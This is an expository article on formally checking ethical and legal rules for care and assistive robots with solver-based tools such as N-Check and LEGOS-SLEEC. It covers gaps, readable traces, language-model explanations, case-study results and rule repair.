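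This example is easy because negating R2 gives C1. In a real rule set, several rules may combine to exclude a concern, and it can be hard to see which ones, so Feng and colleagues have the solver produce a proof with every UNSAT answer. Each line of the proof lists the step that produced it and the earlier lines it depends on, much like the table above.

A separate procedure can check such a proof by working backwards from the contradiction, verifying each line and dropping whatever the contradiction doesn't need. For a line that follows by arithmetic, it uses an SMT solver to check whether the premises could hold while the conclusion is false. Feng and colleagues give the example of deriving A > C from A > B, B > C and C > 5. The solver shows that the first two premises suffice, so the procedure drops C > 5. In the curtain example, the procedure would likewise drop R1 if the solver had included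 it.

Because of the check, users do not have to trust the search itself, but they still have to trust the SMT solver's arithmetic and the translation.

### Termination, size and speed

Feng and colleagues prove in the LEGOS paper that whenever the algorithm stops, its answer is correct, and that it always stops if the user sets a bound. The algorithm can add each rule only once, and it can extend the domain in only finitely many ways before the smallest candidate has to grow. The candidate therefore eventually exceeds the bound unless the search has already ended.

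Without a bound the search may never end. Here is a constructed example, for a robot that makes rounds of a care home:

```
when RoundStarted then RoundFinished within 60 minutes
when RoundStarted then not RoundFinished within 10 minutes
when RoundFinished then RoundStarted within 60 minutes
when RoundFinished then not RoundStarted within 10 minutes
```

A robot that starts one round has to keep making rounds forever. Because a trace is finite, no trace that contains a round can fulfil all four rules, so strictly speaking the rules prevent any concern that involves a round. The solver can't prove this, because an endless series of rounds would satisfy all the rules. The over-approximating query would always have a solution with one more event. With a bound, LEGOS would report bounded-UNSAT, and without one it would keep adding rounds. The group could avoid this by adding a measure such as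 shiftOver and requiring a new round only while it is false.

When there is a solution, LEGOS can guarantee one with the fewest possible objects, though not necessarily the one that takes the shortest time or is most likely to happen. Guaranteeing this can take a lot of computation, so LEGOS also has a faster mode that accepts a reasonably small solution to the over-approximating query instead of looking for the smallest.

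Feng and colleagues tested both modes on 18 properties from four systems, which handled health records, home monitoring of COVID patients, bank transactions and approval of business reports. They ran each property on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, using bounds of 10, 100 and 1,000 objects and then no bound, and loosened the limits on data values along with the bounds. Of the 72 trials, 31 ended in a solution, 36 in UNSAT and five in bounded-UNSAT.

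Each proof of impossibility took less than four seconds. Finding a solution took from 0.04 seconds to 32 minutes. In the slowest case, a user had to delete a health record whose deletion cost rose over time, so the solver had to find a series of actions that earned enough credit quickly enough. The fast mode solved that case in 14 seconds, and its solution was no larger. In the 31 solved trials, the guarantee produced a smaller solution only twice, once by one object and once by three.

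The times were also erratic. In the slower mode, one property of the COVID system took 13 minutes to check with a bound of 1,000 and 17 seconds with no bound. The difference came from which objects LEGOS happened to add first, something it does not directly control.

They also compared LEGOS with nuXmv, an established model checker, on six properties of a NASA air-traffic design. Both programs correctly found all six to be UNSAT in each of two configurations. The programs took similar times on one configuration. On the other, LEGOS took less than 0.2 seconds per property, compared with about 1.5 seconds for nuXmv.

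Rules for care robots seem easier to check than the health-record rules. In the N-Check study, the full set of checks took roughly 20 to 50 seconds for each of the nine systems, on the same model of laptop. That is fast enough for a group to change a rule and rerun the checks during the same meeting. Feng and colleagues describe the traces as optimal in size, so N-Check presumably uses the slower mode.

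### Translations into classical logic

FOL* isn't the only possible target. Yaman and colleagues translate SLEEC rules into a process algebra, a notation for systems whose parts run side by side, while Troquard and colleagues use ordinary propositional logic. Their version of the nursing-home rule has three variables for what the robot senses: the user asks for open curtains (a), is dressed (d) and is highly distressed (h). Three more stand for duties: to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n) and to say why they are staying closed (s). The rule becomes

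$$(a \wedge d \to o)\,\wedge\,(a \wedge \neg d \wedge \neg h \to n \wedge s)\,\wedge\,(a \wedge \neg d \wedge h \to o)$$

A robot can use this formula to work out its duties. If the user asks, is undressed and isn't distressed, the formula entails n and s, so the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains. A duty follows if a solver finds that the rule and the observations can't hold while the duty is false. In the worst case this problem is hard (coNP-complete, meaning no known method is fast on every input), but it becomes easy if every condition is a negated variable and every duty is a variable without negation.

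The main difference from N-Check is that Troquard and colleagues let people ask what the robot *must* do in a given situation, whereas C1 is about something the robot *may* do because no rule forbids it. Their variables stand for duties, not acts, so the formula has no variable for opening the curtains without a request, which the robot has no duty to do. Someone could add one, but the formula still wouldn't capture the 20 minutes in C1, because it doesn't represent time. A separate planner decides when to open the curtains, once the robot has worked out that it ought to.

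The two translations also group exceptions differently. Troquard and colleagues attach each "unless" to the exception before it, whereas N-Check attaches it to everything before it. This makes no difference for the nursing-home rule, but it matters for the drone rule when the temperature is above 35 degrees and nobody is near. In N-Check, the heat cancels the whole rule, so the drone has no duty to sound its alarm. In Troquard and colleagues' translation, the heat cancels only the duty to fly home when somebody is near, so the drone still has to sound its alarm. Troquard and colleagues mention N-Check's grouping as a possible alternative. A team that uses both tools on the same rules should check which grouping it intended.

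Troquard and colleagues also turn the rule into short programs in Prolog and Answer Set Programming, two forms of logic programming. These programs treat whatever they can't derive as false. If nobody has entered that the user is dressed, the program treats the user as undressed. This is convenient when a robot needs to decide immediately, and in this example it errs on the side of privacy. When searching for gaps, N-Check instead leaves unstated measures open, so the solver can give them any values that make the concern possible.

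Logic programs have an advantage where a rule concerns several people. In another of Troquard and colleagues' examples, a post office calls customers by number, but someone can agree in advance to give up their turn to a blind customer who arrived later. The program keeps track of who holds which number and who has agreed to what. Events in N-Check's rule language have a time but can't name a person, so a home with two residents would need separate events and measures for each. This limitation comes from the rule language, not from FOL*, whose objects can have further attributes. In the data-centre example, LEGOS uses such attributes to record which piece of data somebody accessed and its value.

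## Turning the solver's answer into a readable trace

If the rules have a gap, the solver returns a list of objects with a value for every attribute. A nurse or a lawyer can't do much with this list, so LEGOS-SLEEC converts it into a trace and prints the events with their times.

### From objects to printed lines

The conversion takes four steps:

1. Drop every object whose existence attribute is false.
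2. Collect the times of the remaining objects. Each different time becomes a state, and the states go in order of time.
3. Add each event object to the state with its time.
4. Copy the measure values from each snapshot into the state with its time.

Axiom A keeps two snapshots from competing for the same state. A state may have no snapshot at all, in which case any measure values will do. (The worked example in Feng and colleagues' paper has a slip here: the solution's snapshots are at times 1 and 2, but the trace's states are at 1 and 3.)

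For R1 and C1, the solver found a solution in which the user starts undressing and the curtain opens, both at time 0. In the format of the 2024 version of the tool, with underDressed as the only measure, the printout would look like this:

```
C1 exists UndressingStarted while OpenCurtain within 20 minutes
Concern is raised
at time 0: UndressingStarted
at time 0: OpenCurtain
at time 0: Measure(underDressed=False)
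```

The first line of the trace repeats the concern. Each event then has its own line, and all the measures for one moment share a line. Lines with the same time describe the same instant, so their order doesn't matter. Times are given without units, so the reader has to know whether 30 means seconds or minutes.

The last line is misleading. Neither R1 nor C1 uses underDressed, so the solver could have given it either value. But a reader who sees underDressed=False might well conclude that the user is dressed and the trace is harmless.

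### Why a small trace is easier to read

Each event object becomes a line, so a solution with fewer objects usually gives a shorter printout. If an event could be deleted from a smallest solution without breaking a rule or losing the concern, a smaller solution would exist. Each event is therefore in the trace because the concern needs it or because a rule requires it as a response to something else.

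Suppose the rule set also had "when UndressingStarted then CloseDoor within 1 minute". The trace would then include a CloseDoor event, and a reader could find the rule that requires it. A trace that wasn't minimal might also show the user falling, asking for the curtains twice and receiving a visitor. The rules could allow all of these events, but the reader would have to work out that they were unrelated to the curtain opening at the wrong time.

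The participants in the N-Check case studies praised the size of the traces, telling Feng and colleagues that it helped them see which events interfered with a concern.

### A smoke alarm and a late call

Kolyakov and colleagues illustrate the 2025 version of the tool with an assistive robot that has to respond to a smoke alarm. Their table gives the rule as

```
when SmokeDetecorAlarm then CallEmergencyServices within 300 seconds
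```

and the concern as

```
when SmokeDetecorAlarm and((not userDisablesAlarm) or alarmRestarts)
then not CallEmergencyServices within 1 minutes
```

(The missing "t" in the event's name is in the original and does no harm, because the event's definition has the same spelling.) The concern is written as a "when … then" rule, but Kolyakov and colleagues describe it as a fact, so it should start with "exists". They mean that the alarm goes off, the user hasn't disabled it or it restarts, and the robot doesn't call the emergency services within a minute.

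The rule and the concern leave a wide gap. If the alarm goes off at time 0, the rule requires a call at some point up to second 300, and the concern requires that there is none up to second 60. A first call at any whole second from 61 to 300 satisfies both:

```
seconds               0         60                                      300
alarm                 X
no call (concern)     [---------]
call due (rule)       [-------------------------------------------------]
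first call in gap                [--------------------------------------]
```

The printed trace would contain only one of these 240 times. If it were 61, a reader could easily dismiss the call as just one second late, although the same gap allows a delay of five minutes. A diagram like the one above shows the full range of times, but a list of events doesn't. Without a diagram, a tester can find the edge of the gap by changing the limit in the concern. With a limit of 299 seconds instead of one minute, the solver still finds a trace, with the call at second 300. With a limit of 300 seconds, it finds none, because the rule prevents the concern.

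Here is how the trace might look in the older format, with some of the measures that appear in the robot's rules. The printout is constructed, with the event's name spelled correctly:

```
Concern is raised
at time 0: SmokeDetectorAlarm
at time 0: Measure(alarmRestarts=False, humanAssents=False,
           roomTemperature=0, underDressed=True,
           userDisablesAlarm=False, userUnconscious=True)
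at time 61: CallEmergencyServices
at time 61: Measure(alarmRestarts=True, humanAssents=True,
           roomTemperature=40, underDressed=False,
           userDisablesAlarm=True, userUnconscious=False)
```

Of the twelve values, the only one that matters is that userDisablesAlarm is false at time 0. The others could lead a reader to think the trace is about somebody lying unconscious and half-dressed in a freezing room.

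### What the first users complained about

Real printouts were even harder to read because the translation puts every measure into every snapshot. According to Kolyakov and colleagues, the published rule sets have 25 measures on average. The dressing robot has 42, so a trace with three different times would contain 126 values.

Kolyakov and colleagues asked eight people who had written rules with the first version what had caused them trouble. The group included an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers. They complained that the traces contained too many measure values, and that the tool didn't catch typing mistakes or undefined events, so they often had to guess why it had rejected a rule. They also complained that the trace for a gap showed what could go wrong but not which rules were involved, so they had to go through the whole rule set to decide what to change.

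The rule names are missing because of how the search works. When a rule is redundant or a rule set is over-restrictive, the solver returns UNSAT with a proof. LEGOS-SLEEC follows the proof back to the rules it used and highlights the triggers, conditions and deadlines that mattered. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the rule that the curtain must open within 30 minutes of a request is redundant because a second rule requires the robot to signal immediately that it will open the curtain, and a third requires the curtain to open within 20 minutes of the signal. The tool prints all three rules and highlights the clauses that overlap.

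For a situational conflict, the tool gets a proof in two stages. It first finds a situation that leads to the conflict, then adds that situation as facts and runs the solver again. This time the answer is UNSAT, and the proof identifies the conflicting clauses.

When the rules are insufficient, the solver returns a solution with no proof attached. Also, no rule is to blame in the usual sense, because none stopped the robot from opening the curtain.

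### The 2025 redesign

The redesigned tool therefore uses a simpler method to suggest rules. It lists every rule that contains an event related to the concern and cuts the trace down to the information relevant to the concern. It also has a proper editor, which completes names as people type and marks errors.

In the smoke-alarm example, two of the table's four rules contain CallEmergencyServices. One is the 300-second rule. The other forbids the robot from calling emergency services for 600 seconds if it finds somebody on the floor who doesn't agree to a call. This second rule plays no part in the trace, but anybody about to shorten the 300 seconds should see it, because the two rules already conflict when the alarm goes off while somebody is on the floor refusing a call.

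An empty list suggests that the group needs a new rule. But the method matches names, so a rule about MeetingUser won't be on the list for a concern about MeetingPatient.

Kolyakov and colleagues tested the redesign with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each person used both versions, each on a different system, and had to understand and fix the problems the tool reported. In the tests on gaps, the two systems were a network of health sensors and a forest-protection agent. The times below have no stated unit but are presumably minutes.

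| Participant | Time with old version | Time with new version | Listed rules that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.46 (health sensors) | 2.45 (forest) | 1 of 9 |
| Doctor | 3.30 (health sensors) | 1.29 (forest) | 4 of 9 |
| Software engineer | 5.82 (forest) | 2.69 (health sensors) | 1 of 3 |
| Philosopher | 4.26 (forest) | 3.10 (health sensors) | 2 of 3 |

All four were between 27% and 62% faster with the new version. The paper is inconsistent about who started with which version. According to the text, the engineer and the philosopher used the old one first, but the labels in the results table imply that the psychologist and the doctor did. Either way, one pair started with the new version and was still faster with it, so practice can't explain the whole improvement.

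But Kolyakov and colleagues acknowledge that the new editor could explain some of it. With four people, it is also hard to separate the tool's effect from differences between the people. On the health sensors, the doctor with the old version took about as long as the philosopher with the new one. Kolyakov and colleagues don't report whether the fixes were any good.

With the old version, nobody used any of the 31 measures in the health-sensor trace or the 18 in the forest trace. The new version removed them all. People did use measures for situational conflicts, between one and three per conflict.

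The list of rules helped when it was short. For the health sensors, the tool listed three rules, few enough for people to see whether to edit an existing rule or add one. For the forest agent, it listed nine of the 15 rules, so reading the list was not much better than reading them all. Kolyakov and colleagues conclude that the redesign works for situational conflicts but that there is "definitely room for improvement" for gaps. The new printout saved time but gave people no hint about how to fix the problem.

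### Which values matter

Removing every measure was fine for the two systems in the test, but it could be a mistake for others. Suppose R2, the rule that forbids opening the curtain for 20 minutes after the user starts undressing, had the exception "unless smokeDetected". The solver would then find a trace for C1 in which smokeDetected is true. C1 mentions no measures, so a printout limited to what C1 mentions would omit smokeDetected. The reader would see the curtain open while the user was undressing, apparently in breach of R2, and wouldn't see the reason it was allowed. This could happen quite often in a rule set with as many exceptions as the dressing robot's.

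The opposite mistake is also possible. In the smoke-alarm trace, alarmRestarts appears in the concern, but its value makes no difference while userDisablesAlarm is false.

A better criterion is whether the trace depends on the value. *CIll* (2026), which uses language models to help with model checking, applies a similar criterion to hardware traces, which assign a value to every signal in the design. Before the language model sees a trace, CIll shortens it by lifting, which keeps only the assignments needed to force the bad step. The language model can then look up individual signals by name instead of reading the whole trace.

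For a SLEEC trace, a tool could go through the measure values one at a time and treat each as unknown. It would leave the value unknown if the trace still obeys every rule and contains the concern whatever the unknown values are, and restore it otherwise. In the curtain example, this would keep smokeDetected and drop underDressed. In the smoke-alarm example, it would keep only userDisablesAlarm.

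The tool must leave the earlier values unknown while it tests the later ones. Suppose the user hasn't disabled the alarm and the alarm restarts. Either fact alone is enough for the concern to apply, so a tool that tested each value separately would drop both, and the printout would no longer show why the concern applies. Leaving the earlier values unknown keeps one of the two facts, though which one depends on the order of testing.

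### Explanations in sentences

A well-trimmed trace is still a list of event names. The next step would be to turn it into a sentence, such as "The smoke alarm goes off, and the robot doesn't call the emergency services until 61 seconds later." Templates are one way to do this. *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples* (Moreira and Campos, 2024) presents a language for generating such explanations from a model checker's output. Templates are rigid, because somebody has to write one for each kind of result, but they can't add an event that isn't in the trace. They would probably suit SLEEC gaps quite well, since these traces are short and all have the same structure.

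Language models are more flexible. The tool by Kleijwegt and colleagues uses one to explain the output of SLEECVAL, the checker based on process algebra. SLEECVAL's traces need explaining more than N-Check's do because they mark each unit of time with a "tock" event. A five-minute wait measured in seconds would take 300 tocks.

The model receives the rules, their translation into process algebra, the trace and a plain-English description of the robot. It must fill in a form with the two rules involved, a scenario in which they clash, the type of error and two suggested repairs, each with a justification. The tool explains conflicts and redundancies, the faults SLEECVAL checks for, but not gaps.

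Kleijwegt and colleagues tested the language model with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a rule set with deliberate mistakes, for either a care robot or a forest drone. The groups then swapped rule sets and repeated the task without the model. With the model, both groups fixed all four problems, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. Without it, both ran out of time after fixing two. Kleijwegt and colleagues reported that the model cut the time per problem by 63%.

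Both groups worked with the model first, so practice should have favoured the unaided round, although participants may have been tired by then. A bigger limitation is that the model supplied repairs as well as explanations, so people who copied a repair without understanding the conflict would have done just as well. The participants liked the explanations but found incorrect syntax in some suggestions.

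The study also did not measure how often the explanations were true. Running SLEECVAL again will reveal a repair that leaves the conflict in place, but no comparable check catches a wrong explanation. If a model wrote that the robot called late because the user was unconscious, a lawyer reading it would have no particular reason to doubt it.

There is some evidence on how common such mistakes are. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, studied explanations of a verifier's proofs and counterexamples for workflows in financial compliance. They tested them with a round trip. One model turns the formal record C into English, a second turns the English back into a formal record C′, and a program compares the facts in the two:

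$$\text{soundness} = \frac{|F(C) \cap F(C')|}{|F(C')|}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|F(C) \cap F(C')|}{|F(C)|}$$

Here F lists the facts in a record. Low soundness means the explanation includes something that isn't in the record, and low completeness means it leaves something out.

The trimmed smoke-alarm trace has three facts: the alarm at 0, userDisablesAlarm false at 0, and the call at 61. If the explanation reads "The alarm goes off while the user is unconscious, and the robot calls for help 61 seconds later," the second model would recover the alarm, the call and an unconscious user. Two of these three facts are in the original trace, so soundness is 2/3. Completeness is also 2/3, because the explanation omits that the user did not disable the alarm.

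On 420 test records, the best of 16 pairings of large language models produced explanations that passed the soundness check 76.1% of the time. A small model trained for the task reached 90.0%, but it did so by generating explanations in several ways and using the check to choose among them. Its best single setting reached only 61.7%, so the higher score may be due less to the small model than to producing several explanations and keeping one that passes. Some of the failures also came from errors by the second model. In the trained system, the check wrongly rejected about 3.6% of faithful explanations.

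*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) also tests language models' explanations automatically, with a model checker as the reference.

A round trip would be easy to add to a SLEEC tool because the traces are short. It would catch an invented event or measure value, but not necessarily an invented reason. "The robot calls late because the 300-second rule doesn't apply at night" could contain the right events and times and still be false, since the rule has no such exception. Somebody has to read the rule to catch that, so the tool should print the trace and the relevant rules next to the explanation.

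## Deciding whether a trace shows a real gap

A trace proves that the rules allow a behaviour, but people still have to decide whether the rules should prevent it. If they decide that the rules needn't, the concern is called *spurious*. The rules do allow the behaviour, but they don't need to be repaired.

### Questions for the reviewer

Some traces look physically impossible, such as the one for R1 and C1 in which the user starts undressing and the curtain opens at the same instant. Such a gap counts as real if a realistic version of the trace exists, and forbidding the odd feature and searching again is a simple way to check. When the two events may not share an instant, the solver returns a trace in which the curtain opens later, so this gap counts as real. If the solver had reported UNSAT, the gap would have depended on the two events coinciding.

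It also matters who does each thing in the trace, because the rule language has only one kind of event, whoever performs it. In the University of Toronto's *CSI Cobot*, a published rule file for a factory robot that works next to people, RobotStopAction, HumanSaysStop and AssignLiability are all events, though liability would presumably be assigned by a manager or a court. The solver can make any of these happen whenever no rule forbids it.

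A rule can stop the robot from doing something, but it can only govern how the robot responds to what a person does. N-Check doesn't enforce this distinction. For example, a group worried about patients removing their health sensors might write "when MonitoringStarted then not SensorDisconnected within 24 hours". The solver would then find no traces in which a patient disconnects a sensor on the first day. Patients would still do it, because the rule would only have removed those traces from the search.

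Even when the robot could do what the trace shows, the behaviour may be what people want. Feng and colleagues mention a claustrophobic patient who insists on open curtains while being dressed. Under the nursing-home rule, the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user who is highly distressed. Both cases fall under a concern about opening curtains in front of undressed people, so the reviewer has to ask whether anything in the situation would make the behaviour acceptable.

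If some circumstance would make the behaviour acceptable, the concern may be too general. An extreme example is "exists OpenCurtain", which is possible under any rule set that lets the robot open curtains at all. The group can add a condition that excludes the acceptable cases, such as "and not highlyDistressed", and search again. If the solver still finds a trace, the behaviour is possible even without high distress, and the group now has a better concern. If it finds none, the rules already prevent the harmful cases.

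### Names have no meaning to the solver

Some impossible traces are harder to spot because what makes them impossible is common knowledge that nobody wrote down. In their 2024 paper on language models, Feng and colleagues give the example of a camera with one measure for "on" and another for "off". The solver allows both to be true at once.

This can produce a false gap. Here are a rule and a concern, both constructed:

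```
when UndressingStarted then StopRecording within 1 minute
unless cameraOff

exists UndressingStarted and cameraOn
while not StopRecording within 1 minute
```

The solver finds a trace in which the user starts undressing while cameraOn and cameraOff are both true. cameraOn satisfies the concern's condition, and cameraOff cancels the rule. Once the solver must treat the two measures as mutually exclusive, the rule applies whenever the camera is on, and the concern becomes impossible.

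Missing knowledge can also hide faults. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications when its battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning at the same instant. Muting blocks the warning, but without that fact the solver treats the two events as unrelated and reports no conflict.

The statements that Feng and colleagues added to the rule language to link names include these:

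| Statement | Effect on traces |
|---|---|
| `DrinkWater hypernym DrinkLiquid` | Whenever DrinkWater occurs, DrinkLiquid occurs too |
| `MuteNotifications isContradictoryWith SendUserWarning` | The two events never occur at the same instant |
| `ClosingDoor happensBefore LockingDoor` | Nobody locks the door without having closed it earlier |
| `doorOpened mutuallyExclusive doorLocked` | The two measures are never true together |
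| `inWater forbids CarStartSpeeding` | The event can't occur while the measure is true |
| `CollectConsent induces consentObtained` | The measure is true when the event occurs |
| `when LoginConfirmed then loggedIn for 10 minutes` | The measure stays true for ten minutes after the event |

(The paper's written definition of happensBefore has the two events the wrong way round, so that somebody would have to lock the door before closing it. The example and the prompt for the language model have the right order.)

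Write K for the statements a group has accepted. The test for a gap then becomes

$$L(\text{Rules}) \cap L(K) \cap L(c) \neq \emptyset$$

Adding a statement can only remove traces, so it can never create a gap. But it can reveal more conflicts, redundancy and over-restriction, because a rule set has these faults when certain traces are missing.

### Asking a language model for the missing links

Writing these statements by hand is tedious, since even 30 events form 435 pairs. In 2024, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 propose them, using a procedure called LLM-San:

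1. Give the model the grammar of the rule language, all the event and measure names, and a definition and an example of each relation.
2. Have the model write a justification for each pair before it gives a verdict. Feng and colleagues found that it then contradicted itself less often.
3. Run a program that looks for contradictions between the verdicts and removes them.
4. Ask the people who wrote the rules to accept or reject what remains.

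As an example of step 3, suppose the model generates three proposals: slamming a door implies closing it, nobody can close and open a door at the same instant, and slamming a door implies opening it. The first two imply that nobody can slam and open a door at the same instant. The program queries the model to confirm this and, if the answer is yes, drops the third proposal. The procedure always ends, because a proposal can change from accepted to rejected but never back. The procedure catches only proposals that contradict each other, so a false proposal that is consistent with the others passes to step 4.

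The reviewers accepted 53 of the 103 proposals, but the acceptance rate varied widely between the nine systems. They accepted 19 of 27 proposals for the forest-protection system and 15 of 20 for the hospital triage robot, but only 6 of 25 for the system that helps self-driving cars make way for emergency vehicles. There were no proposals for the dressing robot, even though it had more events and measures than any other system. Of the accepted relations, 27 were pairs of events that can't coincide and 13 were pairs of measures that can't both be true. In the second experiment, on the lung-disease app and the dementia robot, the reviewers accepted 64 of 145 proposals, or 44%.

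The relations accepted for the nine systems exposed 13 faults that N-Check had missed, and the reviewers considered all of them relevant. Six were vacuous conflicts and seven were redundant rules. Adding relations can't produce a new gap, so the lack of new gaps isn't evidence that the rules were complete. Feng and colleagues don't report how many of the existing gaps disappeared after the relations were added, which would be more useful to know.

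These error rates are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment. The 2025 tool by Kleijwegt and colleagues doesn't propose relations, and neither does the version of LEGOS-SLEEC that Kolyakov and colleagues describe.

### A second curtain concern

R2, the 20-minute ban on opening the curtain, excludes C1. But C1 was meant for robots that can't sense clothing. For one that can, the concern is:

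```
C2: exists OpenCurtain and underDressed
```

R1 and R2 together do not prevent this. The smallest trace has a single event:

```
Concern is raised
at time 0: OpenCurtain
at time 0: Measure(underDressed=True)
```

The trace contains no request, so R1 does not apply, and no UndressingStarted event, so R2 does not apply either. The solver still accepts a trace in which the user is undressed, because nothing links that measure to the event.

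So far this looks like a fault in the model. The obvious repair is the link "when UndressingStarted then underDressed until DressingFinished", but it leaves the trace untouched. It describes what follows when somebody starts undressing, and in this trace nobody does. The solver also needs the converse, that a user is underdressed only after starting to undress and before finishing dressing again. Write m for a snapshot of the measures, u for a start of undressing and d for an end of dressing:

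$$\forall m\,\Big(m.underDressed \Rightarrow \exists u\,\big(u.time \leq m.time \,\wedge\, \neg\exists d\,(u.time \leq d.time \leq m.time)\big)\Big)$$

The published relations can't quite express this, because they leave open how a trace begins, but FOL* can. With both statements added, the solver has to include the undressing, and R2 then keeps the curtain shut for 20 minutes. The search still succeeds, with a trace such as this one:

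| Time (minutes) | Events | underDressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | UndressingStarted | true |
| 21 | OpenCurtain | true |

This trace is realistic, because someone who is having a bath or has stiff joints could easily still be undressed after 25 minutes. The robot does the opening itself, without being asked, and this exposes the user. So the gap is real, because R2's 20 minutes are too short for some people.

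R1 can even force the robot to expose the user. Suppose the user stays undressed for 40 minutes, and a request to open the curtain comes at minute 5. R1 requires the robot to open it by minute 35, and R2 forbids this up to and including minute 20:

```
minutes               0    5              20             35   40
user undressed        [---------------------------------------]
R2: keep shut         [-------------------]
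R1: open by 35             [-----------------------------]
times left to open                         [-------------]
```

Every robot that obeys both rules opens the curtain between minutes 21 and 35, while the user is undressed. Whether this is undesired depends on who asked, which OpenCurtainRequest does not record. If the user asked, knowing that people could see in, the group might decide that the robot should respect that choice, but it probably wouldn't decide the same for a visitor's request.

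The first trace may also show a real gap. If somebody switches the robot on while the user is already in the bath, the robot never registers UndressingStarted, so R2 never applies. The formula above would remove this case from the search. Before adding a formula, the group should check that it is true of what the robot has sensed as well as of what people do.

### The nine case studies

The main evidence on how often people judge such traces to be real gaps comes from the N-Check study. Feng and colleagues chose nine systems from different fields and stages of development, some with simple rules and some with complicated ones. They split themselves into two separate groups, one that had developed the method and one that wrote and judged the rules.

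For each system, the rule writers drew up the rules, then met to review them by hand and agree on them. In one later session, the developers ran the tool and showed them the problems it found. The rule writers classified each one as relevant or spurious and said which part of the output had helped them decide. The whole project took about 140 hours.

| System | Stage | People | Rules | Real gaps | Spurious concerns | Other faults |
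|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | Deployed | 4 | 39 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Forest protection | Design | 4 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Emergency-vehicle awareness | Design | 2 | 19 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Health-sensor network | Prototype | 4 | 29 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dressing robot | Prototype | 5 | 31 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Factory robot | Prototype | 3 | 20 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Hospital triage robot | Prototype | 4 | 26 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
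| Data-agreement checker | Design | 2 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver-attention system | Prototype | 3 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | | | 233 | 38 | 6 | 30 |

Every system had at least one real gap, and gaps outnumbered all other faults combined. The other faults were 20 situational conflicts, eight redundant rules and two cases of over-restriction. The six spurious results were all overly general concerns, and nobody rejected a conflict or a redundancy. This makes sense because the tool can establish conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone, while a gap also depends on someone's description of undesired behaviour.

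The analysis took 21 to 49 seconds per system, but the discussions took longer. One was about whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. A patient may want to shower or may not want to be monitored, but the system can't use a disconnected sensor to detect an emergency.

Feng and colleagues don't say how this debate ended or which system it was about. The health-sensor network is the obvious candidate, and none of its concerns were ultimately classed as spurious. If the debate was about that system, the group must have decided that the rules needed to deal with the issue.

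A narrower concern would have separated the patient's choice from the system's response. This one is constructed:

```
exists SensorDisconnected and patientAtRisk
while not InformClinician within 10 minutes
```

It accepts that patients will disconnect sensors and looks for cases where an at-risk patient does so and no clinician is told. People could still disagree about whether telling a clinician violates the patient's privacy. Calinescu and colleagues list this kind of disagreement as an open problem and call for methods to help stakeholders agree on which values come first. The N-Check groups settled such questions by discussion, while the reviewers in the language-model study voted on each proposed relation separately and the majority decided.

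### What the numbers leave open

In the table, the more mature systems had fewer gaps per rule. The three systems at the design stage had 18 gaps in 60 rules, the five prototypes had 19 in 134, and the deployed robot had one in 39. This doesn't show that rules improve as a system matures, because the number of concerns each group tested is unknown, and a group that writes 20 is likely to find more gaps than a group that writes two. The participants judged 86% of the reported gaps to be real. This figure measures how often they agreed with the tool when it reported a gap, not how often the rules failed to prevent a concern.

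The published totals for all faults also differ. The abstract of the N-Check paper gives 62, but the results table adds up to 68 without the spurious concerns. A second table, on repairs, covers 63. The difference of five matches the number of situational conflicts found in the emergency-vehicle system and the dressing robot, so the groups may not have repaired those. Kolyakov and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study, also with 233 rules, but give 40 faults. They may have counted only the 38 gaps and the two cases of over-restriction. They also list a doctor and two engineers where the earlier paper lists three engineers. The figure of 38 gaps is more reliable because it appears in both the text and the results table of the N-Check paper.

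The judges were co-authors assessing gaps in their own rules. This could have biased them in either direction, since rule writers may not like to admit they missed something, while co-authors benefit when the tool finds real problems. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but point out that the tool is meant for people debugging their own rules. No outsiders judged the same traces, so it is unknown how often they would have agreed.

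The nine groups weren't independent either. Eight rule writers filled the 31 places in them, so each writer worked on about four systems on average. A concern that occurred to someone in one group could easily have come up again in another.

The earlier review by hand probably reduced the number of faults. Feng and colleagues give it as the likely reason the tool found no vacuous conflicts. A second tool, AutoCheck, also found none, but both tools treat names as unrelated. When the same researchers later added relations between names, they found six vacuous conflicts in two of the same systems, so the review had not removed them all.

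There was also no control group. The gaps remained after people had read and discussed the rules, which suggests that reading alone was not enough. But Feng and colleagues don't say whether the groups had written down their concerns by then. If they hadn't, writing them down was partly responsible for finding the gaps, and a group that checked the same list against the rules by hand might have found many of them without a solver. The University of Toronto publishes the rule sets from before and after validation, so other researchers could run that comparison.

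## Closing the gap and checking the rules again

Once a group agrees that a gap is real, it has to change the rules so that no allowed trace contains the concern. The change can introduce new faults, so the group has to run the checks again.

### Choosing a repair

Kolyakov and colleagues say a gap can be closed by making an existing rule stricter or by adding a new one. The trace helps in choosing between these because it shows what the existing rules required and why that wasn't enough.

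| What the trace shows | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No rule deals with the situation | Add a rule | The curtain opens without a request, so R1 requires nothing |
| A rule applies, but its time limit permits the behaviour | Shorten the deadline or lengthen the ban | The robot has 300 seconds to call for help after a smoke alarm, and calls at second 61 |
| An exception or condition switches the rule off | Narrow the exception or widen the trigger | "unless smokeDetected" cancels the ban on opening the curtain |
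| Harmful and harmless cases look the same | Add an event or measure and use it in a rule | OpenCurtainRequest doesn't record who asked |

A new event or measure helps close a gap only if a rule uses it and the robot can detect it. For example, Calinescu and colleagues add userResponsive to their home-care robot's rule about falls, so the robot needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive. They suggest that it ask "Are you okay?" and use a perception model to check for a response.

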